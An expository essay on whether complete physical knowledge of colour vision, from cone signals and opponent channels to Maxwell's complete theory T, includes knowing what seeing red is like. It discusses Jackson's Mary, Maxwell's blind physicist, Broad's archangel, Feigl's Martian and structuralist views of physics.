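# What a physical theory of colour predicts and what seeing red is like

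## Mary, the colour scientist who has never seen colour

Colour scientists can measure two lights and calculate whether a person with ordinary eyesight will see any difference between them. They can also trace the signals those lights set off from the eye some way into the brain. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether complete knowledge of this kind would include knowledge of how colours look. Much of the modern debate goes back to a short story by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982).

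In Jackson's story, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and eventually acquires all the physical information anyone could have about how people see ripe tomatoes or the sky and come to use words like "red" and "blue". She knows which mixture of wavelengths from the sky stimulates the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye), and how this leads, through the nervous system, to the movements of vocal cords and air that make up the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson finds it obvious that she will learn something when she leaves the room or someone gives her a colour television.

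Mary's odd living arrangements let her learn every physical fact without seeing colour. Jackson thinks it hard to deny that a black-and-white screen could carry all the physical information. Otherwise, he jokes, Britain's Open University, which taught partly by television, would have needed to broadcast in colour. In a 2003 retelling, one of three versions set side by side in the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), Mary is painted white from head to foot and dresses in black, presumably so that she cannot see colour for the first time by looking at her own hands.

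The question, in one sentence, is whether someone could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what red looks like.

If Mary lacks anything, it is knowledge of *phenomenal character*, which is what an experience is like for the one who has it. Examples are how red looks, how a rose smells and how a pain feels. (Many philosophers use the word "qualia" for the same thing.) Phenomenal character belongs to the experience, not to the tomato's surface or the light coming off it, both of which Mary can measure as well as anyone. Jackson used Mary to attack *physicalism*, the view that everything that exists, minds included, is physical. His argument is known as the knowledge argument. In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), he stressed that physicalists claim the world is entirely physical, a stronger claim than that it is largely physical, which few people would dispute.

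Everyone can agree that Mary has a new experience when she sees her first tomato. She had never experienced red before, so she had no such experience of her own to know about, and this is no problem for physicalism. Jackson argues instead that she was missing something about other people. The whole time she was studying them, their experiences of tomatoes had a feature that was obvious to them but that she didn't know about.

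### What counts as a physical fact

Jackson supposes that Mary knows everything in *completed* physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, which nobody has today, and all the causal facts that follow from these sciences. Those facts include what causes each brain state and which further states and actions it causes. Her knowledge has to be this broad because, if she had merely skipped some neuroscience, it would be no surprise that she had something left to learn.

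The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives Mary's knowledge of colour the same scope. She knows how the receptors and neurons work, and the whole network of causes linking light outside the body, processing inside it, and behaviour. She also knows a good deal of psychology, namely the results of psychophysical experiments (which vary a stimulus and record how people respond), provided those results are stated without words for how things look. If an observer turns three dials until the two halves of a disc match, Mary knows the dial settings, the spectra of both halves, and when the observer pressed the button for "same".

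The exact boundary of physical knowledge is harder to draw. The encyclopedia's rough test is that knowledge is physical if one can express it without irreducibly mental terms, but it warns that defining physical *facts* this way would prejudge one of the disputes about the argument. It also reports a stricter proposal by the philosopher Torin Alter, which admits only what one can say in the vocabulary of logic, mathematics, laws of nature and perhaps space and time. The colour science that follows passes the broader test, and Mary would know all of it.

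### Three kinds of cone, three numbers

When studying colour, a physicist describes a light by its spectrum, which is how much power it carries at each wavelength. In daylight the eye samples that spectrum with three types of cone cell, which respond to broad, heavily overlapping bands of wavelengths. *The Perception of Color*, a chapter of the online retina textbook Webvision, gives their peak sensitivities as about 440 nanometres for the short-wavelength (S) cones, 545 for the middle-wavelength (M) cones and 565 for the long-wavelength (L) cones. Thomas Young proposed in 1802 that the eye needed only three kinds of receptor rather than thousands, long before anyone could isolate a cone and shine light through it.

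A single cone carries no information about colour, because its output varies only in size, and a change in either the wavelength or the intensity of light can alter that size by the same amount. Vision scientists call this the principle of univariance. Spitschan and Woelders (2018), in *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control*, state that it makes single photoreceptors colour-blind. In an example from the online textbook chapter *Color Vision*, a 570-nanometre light at 1 watt and a 630-nanometre light at 2.5 watts excite L cones equally, because the extra power exactly offsets the cones' lower sensitivity at 630 nanometres. A person with only L cones could not tell the two lights apart.

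A second type of cone makes it possible to tell the two lights apart. M cones are most sensitive at a shorter wavelength, so they respond much more weakly to the 630-nanometre light than to the 570-nanometre light, even when the 630-nanometre light has two and a half times the power. Colour vision depends on comparing the responses of different types of cone. Each cone is of only one type, so the cones being compared must be at different places on the retina, as Vanston, Boehm and colleagues (2023) point out in *It's not easy seeing green*.

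The calculation is simple. To find how strongly a light excites the L cones, multiply the light's power at each wavelength by the L cones' sensitivity at that wavelength, and add up the products:

L = ∫ l(λ) Φ(λ) dλ

Here Φ(λ) is the light's power at wavelength λ, and l(λ) is the sensitivity of the L cones at that wavelength. The M and S values come from the same sum with their own sensitivity curves. Together the three numbers (L, M, S) form the *cone signal*, which measures how strongly a light excites each kind of cone. *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones* (Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues, 2018) cites typical values. A light of 475 nanometres, which the average observer calls pure blue, excites the L, M and S cones in the proportions 18 : 31 : 47. For a pure green light of 520 nanometres, the proportions are 68 : 89 : 1.8.

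Three numbers hold much less information than a whole spectrum, so lights with very different spectra, called metamers, can produce the same cone signals. This explains why an observer can match nearly any light with a mixture of three others. For a few lights, the observer has to add one of the three to the light being matched. For example, a mixture of blue and green is too pale to match a pure 500-nanometre light, so the observer adds some red to the 500-nanometre side. People who lack one of the three cone pigments get only two numbers, and accept matches that others reject. Mary could predict all of this, and could allow for smaller differences between people's eyes, such as the yellowing of the lens with age.

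The overlap between the curves also means that no light can excite the M cones alone in ordinary viewing. The M curve lies between the other two, which together cover its whole range, so any light that excites an M cone also excites neighbouring L or S cones (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025, *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*).

Mary's cones work, and her black-and-white screen excites all three types. When the picture brightens or darkens, the three responses rise or fall together. Her cones have never responded in the uneven proportions that a tomato produces, and she knows this about herself too, in exact numerical terms.

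### From cone signals to red, green, blue and yellow

Cone signals predict which lights match, but they don't explain some regularities in how people describe colours. Nobody reports a reddish green or a yellowish blue, and people see red, green, yellow and blue as unmixed, unlike orange and purple. In 1872 the physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that vision works with three opposed pairs, red against green, blue against yellow, and black against white. Each pair can respond in one direction or the other, but not both at once. Webvision combines this with Young's idea in two stages, in which three cone types respond first and nerve cells then set the cone responses against one another.

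The opposition is well established, since recordings from the retina and from the relay station between eye and cortex show cells that some wavelengths excite and others inhibit. The names "red-green" and "blue-yellow" describe a pattern in what people say about colours, but *The Verriest Lecture* (Webster, 2020) reviews evidence that they are rather misleading names for the channels that leave the eye. One class of cell compares L with M cones, and the colours at its two extremes are roughly red and blue-green. Another compares S cones with L and M together, and its extremes are purple and yellow-green. The yellow that people choose as pure, with no tinge of red or green, lies about midway between these two axes, and so does pure blue. A third channel, for light against dark, mostly adds the L and M responses together.

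How the brain gets from the one to the other is not settled. Li, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals for color*, imaged the first visual area of the cortex in seven macaque monkeys. They found patches where the two kinds of comparison overlap in just the combinations that a standard model requires for red, green, yellow and blue. This is good evidence for a mechanism, though it comes from anaesthetised animals and concerns only which colours drive which neurons. Webster points to work, some of it also on the cortex, that suggests many channels tuned to many hues, with no special place for Hering's four. Textbooks often present afterimages, such as the bluish-purple patch that follows a long stare at a yellow one, as a demonstration of opponent pairs. But Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*,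 measured the exact hues of afterimages in three experiments and found that they matched the predictions for tired cones, not those for opposed hues.

Colour scientists distinguish between explaining how people discriminate colours and explaining colour appearance, which is easy to confuse with the philosophers' distinction between physical facts and what seeing red is like. Li and colleagues write that the cone-opponent mechanisms of the eye explain discrimination but not appearance. In this literature, the evidence about appearance consists of things like hue names, dial settings and the preferences of neurons. For example, an experimenter asks someone to adjust a light until it is neither reddish nor greenish, and notes the wavelength. Mary has every such note, for every observer, and she knows what causes people to say "reddish" and what they do next. She could learn a finished theory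 of appearance in this sense by reading in her room, without ever seeing red.

### Two kinds of knowledge

By the time she leaves, Mary can start from the spectrum of a ripe tomato under a given lamp, compute the cone signal, trace it through the opponent cells into the cortex, and predict that a particular person will say "red". This is *predictive knowledge*, which lets her derive later states or results from earlier ones, all in the vocabulary of a theory. Knowing what the experience is like for that person seems to be a different kind of achievement. The general claim, the *two-domain distinction*, is that knowing what a physical theory predicts and knowing what an experience is like are different achievements, and neither includes the other.

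The claim Mary illustrates also holds in reverse, because seeing red teaches no physics. A person with ordinary eyesight may look at tomatoes every day for eighty years without finding out that light has wavelengths or that the eye has three kinds of cone. Looking carefully does not help, because of metamers, which are physically different lights that look the same. A yellow patch may send out a single wavelength or a mixture of red and green light, and if the cone signals agree, the viewer cannot see which it is. Even some facts about red itself had to be measured because looking could not reveal them. As Li and colleagues mention, the red that people call neither purplish nor orangish does not occur in the rainbow, since no single wavelength produces it.

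Jackson's article has a second character, Fred, who sees two colours in ripe tomatoes where everyone else sees one. He sorts the tomatoes into two heaps and, after they are shuffled, sorts them into the same heaps again. Physiologists find that his visual system separates two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum, perhaps because he has an extra type of cone. Fred knows what the additional colour is like without studying any physiology, but Jackson argues that the physiologists would not know even if they learned everything physical about him.

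We know from common experience that seeing colours does not teach a person optics. It is less certain that a complete physical education would leave out what red looks like, because that is a judgement about an imaginary woman who has mastered a science that does not yet exist. Jackson conceded in 1986 that the premises of the argument against physicalism were highly plausible but not demonstrable.

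## What it means for a physical theory to predict

Mary's predictions concern colour vision, but a finished physics would allow the same sort of derivation for everything that happens. In the 1960s Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher of science at University College London, asked what such a physics would have to contain and what it could leave out. In a retrospective chapter, *Early work on the metaphysics of science* (2018), he traces the idea to his 1965 master's thesis on how to reconcile the world as physicists describe it with the world as people experience it.

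### A theory that predicts every physical state

A full version of the account comes from Maxwell (2000), in *The Mind-Body Problem and Explanatory Dualism*. He supposes that physicists have found the true theory of everything, T. Pick any isolated system, that is, one that nothing outside it affects, and write down its complete state at one instant, using only T's own terms (mass and charge, perhaps, or whatever replaces them). T and that description together logically imply the state of the system at any later instant, and at any earlier one. The conclusions come out in the same terms as the starting description and in as much detail. If s(t) stands for the state at time t, then T supplies a rule U that turns one state into another:

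s(t′) = U(s(t), t′ − t)

The quantities on the left and right are the same quantities at different times. A *complete physical theory* can make such predictions for every isolated system, including the whole universe. T therefore needs terms that can specify the exact state of any system, and it has to cover every force, because omitting one would eventually make a prediction wrong.

Using Newton's theory of gravity, an astronomer who knows the masses, positions and velocities of the Sun and planets tonight can calculate their positions and velocities next year. She doesn't need to include the fact that Mars looks red. Sunlight does push very slightly on Mars, by an amount that depends on how the surface reflects light, but she would account for this using the surface's reflectance at each wavelength, not how Mars looks.

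To keep things simple, Maxwell assumes that the universe is deterministic. He sets aside quantum theory, relativity and the practical impossibility of measuring any exact state, because he thinks none of them affects his argument. That seems right. A theory that gave only probabilities would still assign them to states described in its own terms, so it would leave out how Mars looks, just as a deterministic theory does. The practical limits don't matter either, because Maxwell is concerned with what T implies, not with what anyone could calculate.

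On this account, T includes a feature only if prediction requires it. Maxwell counts as physical those features that things share, as far as possible, with everything else, and that determine how things change. He writes, "A complete physical description was never intended to be a complete description." If a system has some further feature that T does not need for prediction, T will contain no term for it but will still be complete in the sense physicists want.

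The absence of a word from T proves little by itself, though. The final theory may not have words for temperature and entropy either, and few people would conclude that they lie beyond physics. Maxwell gives a toy example in which T says that all objects are spheres and a second law says that all objects are ellipsoids. The second law uses a concept that T lacks, but it must be true if T is, because every sphere is an ellipsoid. Maxwell thinks that laws about temperature, in so far as they are true, follow from T in the same way. A feature lies outside physics only if T can make all its predictions without a term for the feature *and* no description in T's terms implies that the feature is there.

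Maxwell applies this to experience by putting a conscious person in a space capsule and treating the capsule as the isolated system. A description in T's terms covers the light absorbed and reflected by the cabin walls, the sodium and potassium ions crossing the membranes of the person's neurons, the vibration of the vocal cords and the movement of the limbs. It need not include the colours the person sees, provided the predictions can be made without them.

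That proviso matters because if the look of red moved ions in a way that charges and fields couldn't explain, T would make wrong predictions until physicists added a term for the look of red. Maxwell assumes that this doesn't happen, which raises the awkward possibility that the features T omits cause nothing. His account also does not show that T omits anything. To show that, he needs a further argument, based on what a person blind from birth can and cannot understand. The account by itself supports the more modest point that T's lack of a term for how things look is no evidence that things look like nothing. Maxwell thinks philosophers on both sides have missed this.

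### Results that an instrument can record

Maxwell (1968), in *Understanding sensations*, argues that the task of physics is to predict and explain the result of any possible physical experiment, and that a theory is comprehensive if it can do so in principle. Maxwell counts something as a result only if an instrument could record it, for example as the position of a pointer on a dial, or as lines, dots or patches of exposure on a photographic plate.

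He also gives the condition in terms of understanding. Nobody should need to have had a particular kind of sensation to understand the statement of the result, although a physicist has to use some sense to check it. One physicist may look at the pointer while another feels for it with a fingertip, but both understand the same thing by "the pointer stands at 7". "The lamp looks red" fails the condition because understanding it requires having had a particular kind of sensation.

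Maxwell's argument may seem to succeed by definition, because he excludes statements about how red looks from the results physicists must predict. He admits that the condition restricts the word "physical" and that anyone may use the word more widely, but he thinks his restriction fits ordinary usage, since an experiment whose result no instrument could register would be a very odd physical experiment.

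The admission does little to weaken Maxwell's argument. If physicists started to accept "this looks red" as a result, a physicist blind from birth, who can at present understand every result in the subject, would come across some that she could not understand. The two sorts of statement would still differ, and only which statements count as "physical" would have changed. Maxwell cannot use a definition to establish that there really is something for the condition to exclude. For that he appeals to the reader's own experience of colours, sounds and smells, which he takes to be as well confirmed as anything is.

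### Red as sorted and red as seen

The word "red" is used on both sides of this distinction. Maxwell imagines someone blind from birth who has an apparatus that separates the objects sighted people call red from all others. She could use it to apply the word correctly to tomatoes and post boxes. The property she would be picking out is *red as sorted*, Maxwell's "red1". *Red as seen*, his "red2", is the quality that he thinks only someone who has had the visual sensation of red can understand.

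Because of metamers, the apparatus could not simply compare spectra. It would have to compute cone signals and then apply a rule that reproduces how people sort objects by colour. It would also have to measure the object's surroundings, since Edwin Land's experiments showed that what people see as red depends on more than the light from the object. Because people's cones and lenses differ, it would have to match the sorting of a particular group. These are hard engineering problems, but a blind engineer could solve them as well as a sighted one.

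A physicist would not need either sense of "red" to explain why sighted people sort objects by colour as they do. Maxwell argues that a good physical explanation would refer to light of certain wavelengths and to processes in the eye and brain. An explanation that relied on red as seen would need a special law stating that when an object has this quality and a certain type of brain stands in a certain relation to it, a certain process occurs in that brain. Such a law would apply to nothing else in nature, and he dismisses it as ad hoc.

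He also allows that, in ordinary conversation, "red" may communicate only red as sorted. Two people could agree on which tomatoes are red and still have different sensations when they look at one, and their conversation would not reveal it. But he thinks comparing their brain processes could reveal the difference, so he does not conclude that red as seen is private in principle.

Maxwell also holds that red as seen is a real feature of roses, and that people need the right eyes and nervous system only to find out what sort of feature it is. Phenomenal character belongs to the experience, not to the rose. A reader who thinks that colour as people see it exists only in the viewer can reject Maxwell's claim about roses and keep the distinction between the two senses, since a person could still have the sorting ability without knowing what the sensation is like.

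### A colour match worked out by touch

An invented example shows how much a person could predict using only red as sorted. A red light has the cone signal (4, 1, 0) in convenient units, so it excites the L cones four times as strongly as the M cones and does not excite the S cones. A green light has the signal (2, 4, 0), and a single yellow light has the signal (6, 5, 0). An experimenter shines the red and green lights together on one half of a disc and the yellow light on the other half.

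The cone signal of a mixture is the sum of the cone signals of its parts. This follows from the integral that defines each number, because the power of the mixture at each wavelength is just the power of the red light plus the power of the green. For the L cones,

∫ l(λ) [Φ_red(λ) + Φ_green(λ)] dλ = 4 + 2 = 6

and the M value is 1 + 4 = 5. The mixture's signal is therefore (6, 5, 0), the same as the yellow light's, and the theory predicts that an ordinary observer will see no difference between the two halves.

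The same arithmetic gives further predictions. If the experimenter doubles the red light, the mixture becomes (10, 6, 0). Scaling the yellow light by a factor k gives (6k, 5k, 0), and no value of k makes this equal (10, 6, 0), so the observer will not be able to restore the match with the yellow dimmer alone. For an observer with no M cones, only the first and third numbers matter. The red light and the green light at double strength are then both (4, 0), so they will match. An ordinary observer will see at once that they differ, because M cones respond to them in the proportion 1 : 8.

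Someone blind from birth can do all of this. She can read the spectra from an instrument with a Braille display, look up the sensitivity curves and do the addition. She can check the prediction by having the observer's "same" button punch a hole in a strip of paper, which she can feel. The derivation doesn't depend on the names of the lights, so calling them lamps A, B and C would leave every prediction unchanged. To predict that the observer will call both halves "yellow", she can add a rule for which cone signals lead people to produce which words. The predicted result is still a sound or a mark that an instrument can record.

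### The archangel and the Martian

Four decades before Maxwell, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad imagined a predictor with no practical limits. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism & Its Alternatives*, asked whether the behaviour of a whole always follows from the behaviour of its parts. A clock's behaviour does, so someone who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do from knowing how it is built and how springs and rigid bodies behave in general. As far as anyone knew in 1925, the properties of silver chloride did not follow from those of its parts, and chemists could learn them only by studying samples of the compound. Broad called a law *emergent* when people could discover it only in this way.

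Broad allowed that all of chemistry might turn out to be mechanical. To see what would still be left over, he granted his opponents everything they hoped for: one basic stock of electrified particles, a single set of laws for them and a single rule for combining their effects. He then replaced Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of the day, with a "mathematical archangel" who finds no calculation too hard and perceives the structure of atoms as easily as people perceive haystacks. The archangel could deduce the textbook facts that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them, that the resulting compound, ammonia, has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water. He could not deduce that ammonia has a pungent and characteristic smell. At most, he could predict certain changes in the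 lining of the nose, the olfactory nerves and so on. Broad concluded that whatever laws connect smells with molecules must be emergent, even if all of chemistry is mechanical.

The mechanists have largely been proved right about chemistry, and a computer can now calculate the shape of the ammonia molecule from its nuclei and electrons. This is a reason to be cautious about calling any property permanently unpredictable. But Broad's claim about the smell of ammonia did not depend on the state of chemistry in 1925, because his imagined archangel already had complete knowledge of chemistry.

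The archangel lacks two pieces of knowledge. He does not know that any smell goes with the changes in the nose, and he does not know which smell it is. Broad says that he could learn by being told or by smelling ammonia himself, as though the two were equivalent. Being told would help with the first, but it is less clear that words could supply the second to an archangel who had never smelled anything. Jackson's Mary example shows the difference more clearly, because people can tell her anything about red but cannot show it to her.

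The philosopher Herbert Feigl extended the archangel's predictions, which stop at the nerves, to everything people do and say. His essay *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* appeared in *Concepts, Theories, and the Mind-Body Problem* (1958), edited by Feigl, Scriven and Grover Maxwell. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feigl borrows a question from the physicist Arthur Eddington about what a Martian with no feelings of compassion or piety could know about a commemoration of the armistice. Feigl supposes that the Martian's physics can predict and explain all human behaviour, including every sentence the people at the ceremony will utter. But the Martian entirely lacks the sort of imagery and empathy that depends on *acquaintance*, which is direct awareness of something rather than knowledge of a description of it.

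Feigl includes utterances among the things the Martian can predict, so asking the Martian about grief would not reveal that he doesn't know what it is like. He could write out in advance everything that a widow at the ceremony will say about her grief, including that nobody who hasn't felt it can understand it, and recite it when asked. Correct predictions of what people say about an experience, however many, do not show that the predictor knows what the experience is like.

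Feigl drew a less drastic conclusion from this than Broad did. He thought the Martian lacks acquaintance and what directly depends on it, such as the ability to recognise and label a feeling when it occurs, but lacks nothing that a science needs. He argued that a sufficiently ingenious person who was deaf and blind from birth could use photoelectric cells and pointers read by touch to construct the whole of natural science, including astronomy, and the psychology of vision. He also thought that the blind scientist's theory and the sighted person's report could refer to the same state, and he went on to defend the view that sensations are brain processes. Maxwell held a version of that view in 1968. Feigl and Maxwell were among those who did most to separate prediction from acquaintance, but neither thought the separation showed that the mind is distinct from the brain.

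### Could physicists simply add the missing laws?

If the archangel has to be told which smell goes with which molecule, physicists could add that information to the theory. Maxwell considers an enlarged theory, T*, which is T plus postulates that link physical states to experiences. Given the state of a person's brain, T* would predict that the person is having the visual sensation of red.

Maxwell (2011), in *Three Philosophical Problems about Consciousness and Their Possible Resolution*, concedes that such a theory is possible and objects only that it would no longer explain anything. In 2000 he had roughly estimated how many extra postulates it would need. If there are 10¹⁰ distinct kinds of experience, T* would need 10¹⁰ extra postulates. Each would be enormously complicated, because a great many different patterns of activity in a great many neurons may all accompany the same sensation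 of red. T* would therefore be vastly more complex than T, which has only a few unified laws.

The objection works only if science aims at explanation as well as prediction. On predictions alone, T* is better than T because it predicts everything T does and more. Maxwell has long argued that physicists do not judge theories on predictions alone. In *Aim-Oriented Empiricism and the Metaphysics of Science*, he argues that by accepting only unified theories, they make a substantial assumption, that the universe has an underlying unity. This is a fair account of fundamental physics, but it fits colour science less well. The cone sensitivity curves are tables of measured numbers that nobody has derived from the laws of physics, and colour scientists readily use them. A catalogue of links between brain states and experiences might be respectable science of the same, less ambitious kind.

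The figure of ten billion is also open to doubt, because experiences are related to one another. People can arrange colours by hue, brightness and saturation, and one formula might cover the whole arrangement. In his 2011 paper, Maxwell goes much further. He speculates that all possible sensations, including sights, sounds and smells, lie in a single smooth space, and that only one mapping of this space onto the space of brain processes preserves its structure. He says the idea is perhaps a blueprint for a theory rather than a theory. But if it were right, a single mapping would replace the ten billion postulates, and T* would look much less grotesque than he claims.

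None of this would help Mary, because T* would give her sentences of the form "brain process N is the sensation of red as seen", and on Maxwell's account she would not understand the phrase "the sensation of red as seen". He remarks that understanding all of T* would require a brain capable of every possible experience. Mary could still use T* correctly to predict and name the experience a person was going to have, without knowing what it was like.

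Maxwell does think experiences have another kind of explanation, which he calls personalistic. A person understands someone else's fear or pleasure by imagining being in their position. He considers this a real form of understanding, but one that does not reduce to physics or explain why a given brain process goes with a given sensation.

### Instrument records or observers' experiences

So far a prediction has been about pointer positions and punched holes. Someone might object that this gets things backwards, since a pointer reading matters to a physicist only because it leads her to expect certain experiences when she looks. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, defends a strong form of this idea, developed for artificial agents. Ring's hypothesis is that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own "sensorimotor stream",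 the flow of sensory input and motor output. To know that one's keys are in one's pocket is to predict that one will detect them if one puts a hand there. To say that a wall is red is to predict that we will perceive red if we look at it. (Ring calls this the "predictive knowledge hypothesis", but the phrase covers far more there than Mary's predictive knowledge does.)

If Ring is right, the colour-match calculation is about what a person will see when they look at the disc. A complete physical theory would then be a vast set of predictions about experience, and it would be hard to see how anyone could master it without knowing what the experiences were like.

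The case of the blind physicist is a problem for this view. She and a sighted colleague both know that the red and green mixture matches the yellow light. If that knowledge consists only of predictions about one's own stream of experience, they know different things, because hers concerns holes in a paper strip and his concerns a disc with no visible border. Ring accepts that knowledge is private and might not mind. But each can find mistakes in the other's arithmetic, and a result that refutes her prediction also refutes his, which is what one would expect if they held the same theory. Maxwell's account allows for this because it requires some sensation to check a result, but no particular kind of sensation to understand it. Feigl, an empiricist who believed that all factual knowledge ultimately rests on somebody's direct experience, also distinguished the evidence for a claim from what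 the claim is about.

"Perceive red" is also ambiguous. The agent in Ring's long thought experiment starts with raw pixels, touch and force sensors and a few actions, and uses them to build twelve layers of predictions, the highest of which correspond roughly to doorways, rooms and floor plans. A prediction at the lowest layer is about the value of a signal, such as a pixel. An instrument can record that value, and a blind person could fully understand the prediction. So if the sensorimotor stream consists of signals, predictions about it belong with red as sorted. If it consists of experiences as they are for the person who has them, she can fully understand "I will perceive red" only if she already knows what red is like, and T's vocabulary doesn't supply that knowledge. Neither reading shows that someone who had mastered T would know what red looks like.

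Ring is right that physicists are among the things that physics covers. As Maxwell points out in the 1968 paper, a physicist who could treat all human beings as complicated pieces of apparatus, distinct from himself, would have no reason to suspect that red as seen existed, because he could predict the behaviour of the apparatus without it. But an actual physicist is one of the pieces of apparatus, and by being one he has found out something that he could not have found out by observing the others.

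### Is physical knowledge knowledge of structure?

Maxwell separates the physical from the rest by asking what prediction needs and what an instrument can record. Torin Alter's stricter proposal (2023) separates them by vocabulary, keeping only structural terms, such as those of logic and mathematics. Applying it to the cone theory would mean removing the words "light", "cone" and "match" and describing the pattern that remains. Items of one sort combine by addition, each has three numbers, and by law any two items with the same three numbers have the same effect on a system of another sort. Someone who had never seen anything could understand this description, so the two approaches give the same result for the colour match.

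Alter's and Maxwell's definitions can differ, for example in how they treat mass. Physicists describe what mass does, such as how it resists acceleration and attracts other masses, but mass may also have an inner nature beyond what it does. Alter's definition places any such nature outside physical knowledge. That leaves room for Russellian monism, a family of views inspired by Bertrand Russell on which conscious experience is made from or grounded in these inner natures, which some philosophers call inscrutables. Maxwell's definition does not raise the issue, because prediction requires knowing only what mass does.

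The structural definition also faces an old objection. Russell held in the 1920s that physics gives us knowledge only of structure, and the mathematician Max Newman challenged this view in 1928. Suppose someone claims to know, of four unseen objects, only that some relation arranges them in a ring. If we write their names in a circle on paper, in any order, the relation "has its name next to the name of" arranges the objects in a ring. The claim is therefore true of any four objects, and we learn from it only that there are four. Bueno and Meier point out that, similarly, any structure can be made to fit the unobservable world if it contains enough objects. If physical knowledge were purely structural, the archangel's knowledge of ammonia would amount to an estimate of how many things exist.

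Philosophers disagree about how much damage this does. Russell replied to Newman by letter in April 1928, but Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the text of the reply lacks a crucial "not". *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2022) defends Russell on the ground that Newman never showed structural claims to be uninformative. Alter's wording offers a partial answer, because it allows the vocabulary of laws. Names on a sheet of paper are not related by a law of nature, and the claim that four objects form a ring *by law* is not true of just any four objects. This answer relies heavily on the notion of law, which may not itself be structural. Alter also puts "perhaps" before spatial and temporal terms, which suggests that their status as structural is unsettled too.

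Bueno and Meier choose another remedy. They tie the structure to the world using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's "founded relations", which are real, physical relations that people can experience. This deals with the four objects and the sheet of paper, but it raises a problem for the present purpose. If a relation counts as founded when people can experience it through any of several senses, as they can feel or see that one stick is longer than another, the blind physicist loses nothing. But if some founded relations could be experienced only by sight, the definition would again include what it was meant to exclude.

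*Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* warns that writers in this debate use "structural" more or less interchangeably with "relational", "dispositional" and "extrinsic", and denies that the terms are equivalent. Being fragile is a disposition and being an aunt is a relation, but neither is obviously a matter of pure structure. An argument that switches from one of these terms to another may prove less than it appears to.

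These difficulties would matter more if the case for separating physical knowledge from knowledge of experience depended on the structural definition. David Chalmers's argument for the separation includes a premise which implies that physics is purely structural, but Alter and Pereboom argue that one can restate the argument without that premise. Maxwell's condition doesn't assume that physics is purely structural either. A statement meets this condition if a person could understand it without having had a particular kind of sensation, and "this lamp has the cone signal (6, 5, 0)" meets it whether or not there is more to a cone than structure.

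## Why complete prediction seems to leave out what red is like

Maxwell (1966) argued in *Physics and Common Sense* that physics cannot predict colours as people experience them, and he set the argument out more fully two years later in *Understanding sensations*. His argument is based on the observation that someone blind from birth can understand the statement that a lamp has the cone signal (6, 5, 0) as well as anyone else, but doesn't seem able to understand what sighted people mean when they talk about how the lamp looks.

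### Maxwell's argument from blindness

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- A person can understand every term of physics, such as "mass", "charge" or "wavelength", without having had any particular kind of sensation.
- The same is true of everything that a physical theory predicts.
- Nobody can fully understand "red", in the sense of red as seen, without having had the visual sensation of red.
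- Some things are red in this sense.

Maxwell concludes that no set of physical statements, however comprehensive, implies that a poppy is red as seen or that someone is having the sensation of red. A complete physical description of the world would therefore leave these facts out.

To show that physics leaves out something real, Maxwell needs the premise that some things are red as seen. Physics would imply nothing about red as seen even if the premise were false, so that failure alone doesn't show that physics is incomplete. Physics also doesn't imply that anyone is bewitched, and nobody thinks it incomplete for that reason.

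The premise about predictions needs a small qualification, because a physical statement can entail one that a blind physicist would not fully understand. For example, "the pointer stands at 7" entails "either the pointer stands at 7 or this poppy is red as seen". But the inference would be valid with anything else after the "or", so it gives no information about the poppy. To deduce anything definite about red as seen, a physicist would need a definition that linked the term to physical terms, as geometry links "ellipsoid" to "sphere" in Maxwell's toy example. A blind physicist could learn the term from that definition. If no amount of physics could teach it to her, then no such definition exists, and physicists cannot deduce that anyone is having the sensation of red.

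Maxwell thought that knowing what red is like depends on the history of a person's brain, not on whether her eyes work. In his 1968 paper, he supposes that scientists can artificially produce, in the brain of someone blind from birth, the process that occurs in sighted people when they have the sensation of red. A sighted person who knows when the process is occurring could teach her a word for it. She could then use the word to tell the sighted person, or another blind person with the same training, what she was experiencing. A fourth person with a complete physical description of the process, but in whose brain it had never occurred, would not understand what the other three were telling one another. He would know exactly why he didn't understand, and what would have to happen in his brain before he could.

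### Jackson's Mary and Nagel's bat

Jackson's 1982 argument starts from what one person, Mary, knows rather than from what words mean. If she has all the physical information about colour vision and still gains new information when she sees a tomato, then some information is not physical.

Maxwell's version does not need an imaginary scientist who knows everything. One can take each term of existing physics and ask whether a blind person could understand it. Maxwell (2011) thinks this a great advantage over two related arguments, which rely only on what is conceivable. In one, a person with the same physiology as other people sees blue where they see red. The other concerns a "zombie", which in philosophy is a creature physically identical to a human being but with no experiences. Maxwell's version does have the advantage that blind people exist, but there is no finished physics yet, and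 Maxwell has to assume that blind people will find its terms as easy to understand as "mass".

One advantage of the Mary example is that her eyes and brain work. The brain of someone who has never seen anything may be unable to form an image of a colour, so that person's ignorance might reveal a limit in them and not in physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* reports another advantage that the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Yujin Nagasawa have pointed out. If a physicalist simply insists that Broad's archangel would know the smell of ammonia, the discussion stalls. But a physicalist who insists that Mary knows what red looks like before she leaves the room has to explain why she seems to find out when she does.

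In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974, reissued 2024), Nagel argues that there must be something it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar, as most bats do, but that humans cannot conceive of it. Humans can study the bat's brain without a similar obstacle. Nagel calls the workings of an organism's body objective facts "par excellence", meaning that creatures with quite different senses could observe and understand them. Facts about what an experience is like seem to be accessible only to creatures similar enough to the one having it to take up its point of view.

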